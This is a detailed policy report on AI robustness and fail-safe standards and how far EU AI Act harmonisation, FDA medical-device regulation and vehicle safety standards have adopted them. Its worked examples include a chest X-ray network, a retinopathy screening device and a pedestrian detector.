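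### Why European adoption was not enough

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. One of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, then writes a standard or adopts an international one. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021) explains that the presumption of conformity applies only after this publication, and that companies can still demonstrate compliance by other technical means.

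The presumption also applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. A harmonised standard on record-keeping would therefore give the maker of the X-ray network no presumption about robustness.

The European edition of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023, has the same text as the original, and the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. It also contains only guidance and recommendations. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that such documents cannot give a presumption of conformity.

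The adopted report is not a harmonised standard, although Tamponi and colleagues call it an "existing harmonised standard". CEN and CENELEC also began adopting Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, which covers formal methods, as a full European standard, but had not published it by December 2024. Even a full European standard would still need the Commission to cite it.

The series has nevertheless influenced official advice. AESIA's non-binding guide sets out the same six steps as Part 1 and cites both Part 1 and Part 2. In one of its examples, the provider of a system that recommends employees for promotion finds no suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical tests, and its design team sets the thresholds. A Spanish company could therefore follow much of the ISO/IEC procedure on its regulator's advice without gaining any presumption of conformity.

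### Where ISO/IEC 24029 falls short of the Act

The Joint Research Centre's brief notes that ISO/IEC standards have begun to cover some robustness techniques for certain types of AI system, though it does not assess the 24029 series by name. It suggests that harmonised standards build on the existing ISO/IEC standards, but it also calls for requirements that apply across high-risk systems, including criteria for choosing robustness measures and the conditions in which providers must test, monitor and report robustness.

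The draft of Part 3 comes closest, since it requires developers to justify their thresholds and test against them. But it covers only neural networks, while the Act also applies to other kinds of AI. The series also deals mainly with changes in the input, so it offers little help with the backup and fail-safe plans in Article 15.

The Joint Research Centre objects more broadly that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI instead of the people it affects. A missed collapsed lung may kill a patient while posing little risk to the manufacturer's revenue, so a threshold that is reasonable for the business could be unacceptable under the Act.

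Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration only partly covered the Act's requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan et al., 2023), from the same centre, listed robustness among the subjects where mature standards were of special interest for filling gaps. It also noted that the European planning group did not consider technical reports, because they have no normative content.

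The second report examined eight IEEE documents, not including P7009. It found useful material on bias, human oversight and record-keeping, and encouraged European committees to draw on IEEE's work. The committees could in principle also draw on IEEE 7009 for fail-safe plans. However, adopting an IEEE text would need a separate arrangement, whereas ISO and IEC have standing agreements with CEN and CENELEC for adopting each other's work.

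### Which European draft covers robustness?

CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is writing the Act's standards. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, and JTC 21 at first planned to cover five of them in one trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists these five as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

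JTC 21 has since divided the framework into parts and renumbered them. In December 2025, AESIA named prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", as the coming standard for assessing robustness. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy has moved to Part 4, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

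Robustness is now covered in Part 5, which has the planned number EN 18229-5. The entry *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German project and lists no draft. A buyer could still mistake Part 2 for the robustness standard, because DIN lists a draft of it, dated January 2027, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency.

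### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the law came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first deadline.

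| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, cites missing standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

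By late October 2026, the Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for complying with the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. A manufacturer that follows the standard has good evidence about its procedures, but no presumption that its X-ray network is robust.

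All the other standards were still in development. For Part 5 to be available when the rules for stand-alone systems take effect in December 2027, JTC 21 has to finish a draft, put it out for consultation and get it approved, and the Commission then has to assess and cite it. Without Part 5, providers will have to decide for themselves what "an appropriate level" of robustness means and defend their interpretation.

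### Medical devices and vehicles

The AI Act divides regulated products into two groups. Medical devices are in the group covered by Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply in addition to the product's own law. These requirements apply to the X-ray network if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for software that supports diagnosis. From August 2028, the manufacturer must then meet Article 15 as well as the medical device rules.

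It is unclear how well the JTC 21 standards will suit such a product. StandICT.eu's call for experts describes the trustworthiness framework as a way for companies with Annex III systems to obtain the presumption, and Annex III covers stand-alone uses. Medical devices may need requirements beyond the general ones.

Vehicle approval law is in Section B, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the products it covers. Instead, the Act amends the laws under which authorities approve vehicles. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the Act's full title, which lists the regulations concerned. These amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. A carmaker whose pedestrian detector met EN 18229-5 would therefore gain no presumption of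 conformity under vehicle law, though the standard could still influence later approval rules.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the law's stated reason is that applying the Act and the machinery regulation together might lead to overlaps. Manufacturers of medical devices could make a similar argument, since medical device law already requires them to manage risks.

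### Criticism of how standards are made

Critics complain first that European standards take too long to produce. The average is six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that the AI committees had often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover. But if a committee hurries, it may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The Joint Research Centre therefore asked for both faster drafting and deeper agreement.

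In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow interim drafts to support conformity, and clarify the use of common specifications, a fallback when standards are not ready. These changes could help if a later standard falls behind, but they have not been adopted.

Another complaint is that the standards are expensive. One retailer charges €153 before tax for the 31-page ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because copyright restricts access to the standards. Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work, but IEEE 7009 is available for free.

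The argument for free access is stronger when a standard has legal effect. In the Malamud case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the AI Act's standards, discusses the case under the heading "Unjustifiable Costs". The ruling should matter for EN 18229-5 once the Commission cites that standard, but it does not make access to an uncited technical report free.

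Participation is also expensive. At a January 2026 event, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part (slides in CEN and CENELEC, 2026). National standards bodies hold the votes, and ETUC pointed out that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 members of CEN and CENELEC. Luxembourg's national AI committee alone has 28 delegates, according to Portail Qualité. ETUC has a formal right to give an opinion on a standard, but described this right as having "limited teeth".

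Outsiders have also had trouble finding out who takes part. In May 2025 someone asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups, and later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Without the affiliations, it is hard to check how far industry dominates the committee.

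JTC 21 has taken some steps to widen participation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee has a task group on inclusiveness, with co-chairs from ETUC and the consumer organisation ANEC. Anyone can comment on drafts during public consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Standards in support of AI Act*. But experts have settled most of the text by then, and a patients' group would need time and technical knowledge to object to a robustness metric.

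The hardest objection to answer is that technical committees end up making value judgements. How many missed collapsed lungs are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms is partly a moral and political question. Defenders of the system can reply that elected legislators set the requirements and the Commission checks each standard before citing it. This is a good answer for matters such as how to calculate a confidence interval, but it is less convincing for thresholds, because the legislators asked only for an "appropriate" level of robustness.

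JTC 21 could avoid the judgement by leaving thresholds out of EN 18229-5. The Joint Research Centre accepts that a general standard may be unable to specify how to measure robustness for every AI system. But each manufacturer would then have to choose its own thresholds, without even the public consultation that JTC 21's drafts go through.

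## How far has medicine adopted them?

There is little public sign that medicine has adopted any of the three. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, recognises more than a thousand standards, but its three updates to that list between June 2025 and August 2026 added neither ISO/IEC 24029 nor IEEE 7009. WHO has published guidance on ethics and regulation that overlaps with FG-AI4H's deliverables, but no regulator appears to require or cite the group's testing procedures. No manufacturer appears to have reported using any of the three to get a medical device authorised. Some may have done so without disclosing it publicly, since much of what manufacturers send to the FDA is confidential.

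Manufacturers rely mainly on older standards for managing risk and developing software, and on newer guidance on machine learning. Few of their products have public evidence that they work across hospitals and groups of patients.

### The FDA's list of recognised standards

When the FDA recognises a standard, a manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to it and use that declaration to meet some of a submission's requirements. Congress created this arrangement in 1997, according to FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2026), the notice of its August 2026 update. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that conformity may not be enough for approval.

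Of the 35 new entries in the August update, 31 concern dentistry. The only new software entry covers how to represent sleep and physical activity data. In February 2026 the FDA had added five software documents. Only one was about machine learning, a cybersecurity document called AAMI CR515 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. The June 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) has no new software entries.

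The FDA could have recognised one of the documents in an earlier update, but not in the first 21 months after ISO/IEC published Part 1 of the 24029 series. Around the start of 2023, the agency recognised AAMI CR34971, a guide to risk management for machine learning. An AAMI adviser told TechNation, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, that this was the first AI-focused document the FDA had recognised. The FDA's searchable database would show any entry made between then and March 2025.

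The FDA has been slow to recognise standards for software generally. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green downloaded the agency's database of recognised standards in September 2024, when it held 1,671 entries, and found no growth in software standards despite the spread of AI. The lawyer concluded that the FDA was putting too little time into AI standards. The data leave out standards that the FDA has since dropped, so they are a poor guide to older trends.

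The form of these documents does not prevent the FDA from recognising them. The EU cannot give a presumption of conformity to a technical report, but the FDA has recognised several informative documents, including CR34971 and an AAMI report on agile software development. It also recognises many IEEE standards, including one on how insulin pumps exchange data with other devices. Anyone can recommend a standard for recognition, so a manufacturer that wanted to rely on IEEE 7009 could recommend it.

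A more likely obstacle is that the documents would save a reviewer little work. ISO/IEC 24029 contains nothing specific to medicine and lets the developer set the thresholds, so a reviewer would still have to judge whether the chest X-ray network misses too many collapsed lungs.

FG-AI4H has had more influence, through the WHO publications described earlier. For example, a 2026 review of American AI devices cites the WHO publication on regulatory considerations, though that publication contains no test that a product could pass or fail. A manufacturer that already follows ISO 14971 will also cover part of the group's checklist, even if it has not read the checklist.

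### What manufacturers and regulators rely on

ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, and IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of their software. The Johner Institute lists both among the standards the FDA recognises. Regulators have added several AI-specific documents. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. The FDA has issued guidance on AI-enabled devices and on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree future updates in advance. In the EU, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board published joint guidance in June 2025 on how the AI Act fits with device law.

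| Document | Status | Robustness | Monitoring | Safe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | third edition, 2019 | identify hazards, including those from changed conditions | collect and review information after release | reduce risk by design first, then by protective measures, then by warnings |
| AAMI TIR34971 and BS 34971 | guidance, 2023 | consider how data and learning can cause harm | consider how performance can change in use | apply the ISO 14971 process |
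| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | no test of a model's performance | investigate and fix reported problems | stricter development where a failure could cause more harm |
| IMDRF principles | final, 2025 | test in clinically relevant conditions, on data independent of the training data | monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining | no particular design |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | draft, 2025 | give evidence across demographic groups | plan for the device's whole life cycle | describe risks and controls |
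| FDA guidance on change control plans | final, 2024 | test each planned update against set criteria | specify how to carry out and check updates | hold back an update that fails its criteria |
| Joint EU guidance | non-binding, 2025 | meet the AI Act's requirements alongside device law | combine monitoring under the two laws | meet the requirements of both laws |

The maker of the X-ray network could use ISO 14971 to manage the risk from the hospital's new machines. It would list their unfamiliar contrast as a possible cause of missed collapsed lungs, estimate how often misses would happen and how badly they would harm patients, and then reduce the risk. Accepting images only from tested machines would be a protective measure. A warning in the manual would be weaker because it depends on someone reading it and noticing the new equipment.

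AAMI and BSI, the British standards body, developed the 34971 guide because a risk team used to ordinary devices might not think of such a cause. Pat Baird, who co-chairs AAMI's AI committee and works for Philips, told TechNation that "the risk management process is the same", but that the technology can fail in a few new ways. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that the two organisations published the guide in 2023 as a technical information report and a British Standard, based on the 2022 version that the FDA had recognised.

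IEC 62304 is less suited to neural networks. It divides software into three safety classes according to the harm a failure could cause, and requires more detailed design and testing in the higher classes. This works for the code that sorts the hospital's queue, including the line that turns a missing score into a zero. But a reviewer cannot read millions of weights and find the one that causes the network to miss faint lines, so a company can follow IEC 62304 carefully and still have a network that fails on the new machines.

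The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers more of this problem. The agency published it in January 2025 and takes what it calls a total product life cycle approach, from design to use (FDA, 2025). The guidance is not yet final, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will be non-binding, though manufacturers usually follow FDA guidance because departing from it means explaining why.

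A change control plan would help with the new X-ray machines. Normally a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device has to apply again. A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely effects on safety. For example, it might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network on films from a new machine, as long as sensitivity stays at 87% or above on at least 100 new films with a collapsed lung. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer does not have to apply again to release an update that passes the plan's tests.

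The law firm King & Spalding (2024) reports that the FDA widened its terminology from machine learning to AI in general in the final guidance of December 2024, although most of the plans it had reviewed involved machine learning. The agency accepted its first plans in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them.

The joint EU guidance came out a year before the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's requirements for medical devices to August 2028, so any dates in the guidance may be outdated.

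Two newer specifications, AAMI CR515 and IEC PAS 63621, cover narrower subjects. Arnett, writing in a magazine for hospital equipment managers, suggests that hospitals can ask suppliers about CR515 when they buy a device. PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), covers data management, including how developers sample, clean and augment their data.

None of these documents sets a general limit on how far performance may fall between hospitals. The manufacturer proposes the figures, as it does under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, but here an FDA reviewer sees them before the device goes on sale and can object. This review is a safeguard against a manufacturer choosing an easy threshold, but it depends on what the reviewer asks for. Outsiders usually see only a short public summary of the result.

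### How many devices, and what is known about them

The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology has the most. Manufacturers usually use the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is quicker than proving safety and effectiveness from the beginning, but the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence for the older device.

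In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device cleared up to 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Test of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

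Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses. Lunde attributes these weaknesses to the reliance on older devices for comparison, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several sites. Lunde also warns that poorer countries often treat FDA clearance as enough reason to use a device without testing it locally.

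The figures probably overstate the problem. A search can miss a trial whose registry entry doesn't name the device, and some devices don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Software that removes noise from a scan, for instance, mostly needs evidence that the cleaned image is accurate. A network that sets the order in which a radiologist reads films is different, because a missed case can delay treatment.

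Two earlier studies examined the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. In 2021 Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the test began. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned results for demographic subgroups. In 2024 Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries gave the patients' race or ethnicity, fewer than a fifth gave their ages, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results.

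A manufacturer may have run a test and shown the FDA the results even if the public summary omits them. But a hospital has to choose a product using public information and whatever the supplier agrees to share, and an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the only figure in a summary is that the X-ray network found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs. It might have found 76 of 80 in patients X-rayed standing up (95%), but only 14 of 20 in those X-rayed at the bedside with portable machines (70%). An emergency department that mostly uses portable machines would then get much worse results than the summary suggests.

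The summaries are also a poor source on failures, because they describe a device at authorisation and cannot include what went wrong afterwards.

### Recalls

In 2025 Lee and colleagues matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

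In a recall, the manufacturer may fix the software in place rather than have the hospital return the product. Some of the faults may have been unrelated to AI, since the FDA's list includes whole scanners that contain one AI feature.

The lack of a recall does not show that the other 94% of devices are robust. A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and staff could easily overlook a drop in sensitivity like the one in the earlier hospital example, while a loss of function is much easier to see. Recall records therefore probably undercount the gradual and local drops in performance that robustness testing is meant to find.

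### An eye screening device that refuses to answer

Medical AI can be made to fail safely without IEEE 7009. In April 2018, six years before IEEE published that standard, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. Retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. The device gives its result without a doctor interpreting the images.

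An operator in a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. The software first checks whether the images are good enough. If they are, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If not, the operator tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A patient whose images remain inadequate goes to a specialist without an AI result.

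Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images to determine who had more than mild retinopathy, which they could do for 852 people. The device gave a result for 819 of these (96.1%) and none for the other 33.

| | Device refers | Device clears | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
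| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | – |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | – |
| All 852 | 238 | 581 | 33 |

Among people with a result, sensitivity was 87.4%, against the trial's target of 85%, and specificity was 89.5%. With only 198 cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The device would have failed under a rule that the whole interval must lie above the threshold, like the cautious one described earlier for ISO/IEC 24029-3.

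Withholding uncertain results made the device safer, because all 33 people without a result then needed to see a specialist. If retinopathy was as common among them as among the others, about eight had it. Software that treated a missing result as normal, as the hospital's queueing software did, would have sent those eight home in addition to the 25 patients the device missed.

The refusals led to few extra referrals in the trial. The device flagged 238 of 852 people (28%), and the refusals raised the total referred to 271 (32%). But the operators were trained and could widen the pupils of anyone whose first images were poor, which they did for nearly a quarter of the participants.

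Conditions are often worse in ordinary clinics. The field study by Beede and colleagues, listed in the ISO/IEC bibliography, followed a different retinopathy system, developed by Google, in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so the photographs were poor. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another site on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that seemed clear enough to them.

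A referral protects patients only if they see the specialist. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, a quarter of those without a result have retinopathy, and half of them never reach the specialist.

| Share without a result | People referred without a result | Cases lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 50 |
| 21% | 2,100 | about 260 |

The Thai figure counts images, not people, so the second row is only illustrative. Still, the same fail-safe rule can work well in one place and badly in another, depending on the lighting and the distance to a specialist. The developers could loosen the quality check, but the software would then judge more bad images and probably make more mistakes. The Thai project adopted a better fallback, in which specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

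The quality check catches images that are too dark, but the device can still miss disease in a sharp one. Software that looks only for retinopathy may clear a patient whose photograph shows glaucoma or a tumour, so the patient and the clinic have to know which diseases the test does not cover.

### Clinical tools built on language models

A tool's intended use mainly determines whether device rules apply to it, including when it is built on a language model. The rules usually don't cover a general chatbot if the company doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people ask it about chest pain. US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that writes a diagnostic report from a chest X-ray would normally count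 as a device. A model that summarises a patient's written records might not count as one.

In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It classifies a tool's risk along two axes: how independently the tool acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first axis runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act up to fully autonomous action. A tool that explains what a collapsed lung is would rank low on both axes, while one that ordered treatment for it without asking a doctor would rank high on both.

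The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices contains 26 questions and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA paper does not settle which tools count as devices. The FDA paper also does not specify how much testing each level of risk requires or how the levels relate to the agency's existing device classes. Agents that plan and carry out several steps may count as devices, depending on their function.

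Manufacturers must still show that tools classed as devices are safe and effective. Covington adds that they must evaluate the finished product, even when it depends on another company's language model. This is difficult if that company can update the model at any time, because earlier test results may no longer apply after an update, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. The FDA asked whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect such updates, and suggested that model developers might voluntarily file information that manufacturers could cite in their applications.

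The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this, because no test set can cover everything a patient might type. But monitoring finds a dangerous answer only after someone has received it, and it works poorly if nobody checks the answers against what happened to the patient. This approach suits a tool that drafts letters better than one that advises on insulin.

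A pilot programme called TEMPO already makes a similar trade for some digital devices, including ones that do not use language models. Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how the device performs in use. Four companies had joined by late August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Safe failure is important for such a product because a patient may mention suicide during a session. The agent would then need to recognise the danger and bring in a person quickly, because refusing to continue could leave the patient worse off.

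Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the discussion paper. Covington had warned in August that formal policy might be months or years away. In October, according to Taylor, the agency made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The FDA would then need to take another round of comments on the draft before finalizing it.

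## How far has road transport adopted them?

Road transport has adopted little from any of the three efforts. The clearest link is in the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction lists ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 among the documents that can provide additional guidance. A carmaker can therefore conform to PAS 8800 without running any of the tests in TR 24029-1.

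The reference could still be useful. According to ISO, PAS 8800 deals mainly with machine learning but does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. An engineer working on a pedestrian detector could find some of those details in the 24029 series.

No vehicle standard, regulation or company safety report appears to cite IEEE 7009, although stopping a car safely after a failure is the kind of problem it covers. IEEE has a separate standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions behind safety models for automated vehicles. An interview in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* traces that work to a safety model that Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary, offered to the industry in 2017.

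### ITU's focus group on driving

The ITU/WHO group covered only health, but ITU also ran a focus group on driving. According to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving*, the driving group sought international agreement on a minimum performance level for AI drivers, at least equal to that of a competent and careful human. It closed in September 2022 and passed three deliverables to Study Group 16, which was also the health group's parent group.

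ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), the main technical document, sets no such minimum. It specifies the data a vehicle should output, including the time, its own position and speed, and the road users around it, so that others can judge its driving afterwards. If a car passes too close to a cyclist, investigators could use the record to work out the gap. The document leaves it to future standards and regulations to define how small a gap counts as a near miss. Like the health group's deliverables, it is informative rather than normative.

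The protocol also relies on the vehicle's own perception software for its data, so if the software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from the record. Data from roadside sensors or other vehicles could fill the gap, and ITU designed the format to be compatible with both.

ITU presented the results to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents. The results included a report on three sites that monitor automated vehicles. GRVA later drafted global rules that require data recording and monitoring, but there is no public sign that those rules use ITU's protocol.

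### One hazard in five vehicle standards

The industry relies mainly on its own standards, and a single hazard shows how they divide the work. A driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) at dusk when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps into the road. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second (7 m/s²). Its stopping distance is

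13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres

The car stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian 30 metres away, but hits them at about 32 km/h if the detector finds them only at 15 metres.

| Document | Subject | Possible reason the car fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electrical and electronic systems | a loose connector blanks the camera |
| ISO 21448 | harm without a fault | the camera works, but the coat barely stands out from the road |
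| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | the training data contain few people in dark clothes at dusk |
| ISO/TS 5083 | the automated driving system as a whole | the planner drives too fast for the range of the detector |
| UL 4600 | the safety case | the developer never tested the claim that the car can stop in time |

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. Higher grades require stricter development. Nobody in a driverless car can brake, so the third factor gets the worst rating. For the loose connector, the engineers might require the car to detect a blank image within a tenth of a second and switch to another sensor.

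But if the camera and software work as designed, there is no fault to find. ISO 21448 covers this case, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. They look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as poor light combined with dark clothing, and then change the design or restrict its use. Limiting the same car to 30 km/h, for example, would reduce its stopping distance to about 9 metres, so detection at 15 metres would be early enough. It is harder to find conditions that nobody has thought of.

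PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. Its users turn the vehicle's needs into requirements for the network and its data, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians 25 metres away at dusk. The tests in the ISO/IEC 24029 series could then measure how much the network's miss rate rises between noon and dusk. ISO does not set the maximum, explaining that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on acceptably low risk. It also leaves hazard analysis to the other vehicle standards.

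PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) may soon change. Its catalogue entry marks it for revision, although in March 2026 ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system, and one of its annexes applies PAS 8800 to such systems. It replaced ISO's 2020 technical report *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, which ISO withdrew in May 2025. When engineers work on the whole system, they can solve the dusk problem without improving the camera network, for instance by adding a lidar or having the car slow down as the light fades.

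UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. A developer might claim that its car can stop for pedestrians at dusk and cite track tests as evidence. An independent assessor could notice that every dummy in those tests wore a light-coloured coat. The standard sets no pass mark for detection, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, drew on UL 4600 for its safety case framework.

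Regulators have been slow to test for this hazard even in ordinary cars. A UN group on automatic emergency braking agreed in Tokyo in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new requirements are due to take effect in September 2028, with transitional periods running to 2030 or 2031.

### The fallback in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The system drives, but a person must stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h from January 2023. The fallback works as follows:

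1. When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving.
2. If the driver does not respond, the warning becomes more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car may start a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it can start at once.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s².
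5. It stops, unless the driver takes over first.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the limit. The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. At 60 km/h, it takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

The braking limit gives following drivers time to react, but they may still find a stationary car in a fast lane. The amended regulation allows lane changes, so a suitably equipped car can try to reach the hard shoulder. To do this, it needs working side and rear sensors, which may be what failed.

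The sequence would not help the pedestrian at dusk. The system requests a takeover only when it detects a situation it cannot handle, and failing to detect the pedestrian would not trigger a request. Even if the system did make one, 10 seconds would be far too long. The regulation covers imminent collisions separately, through emergency braking, but this also depends on detection.

### The UN's global rules of 2026

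On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that each country must write into its own law. UN Regulation 185 allows countries that approve vehicles before sale to recognise one another's approvals.

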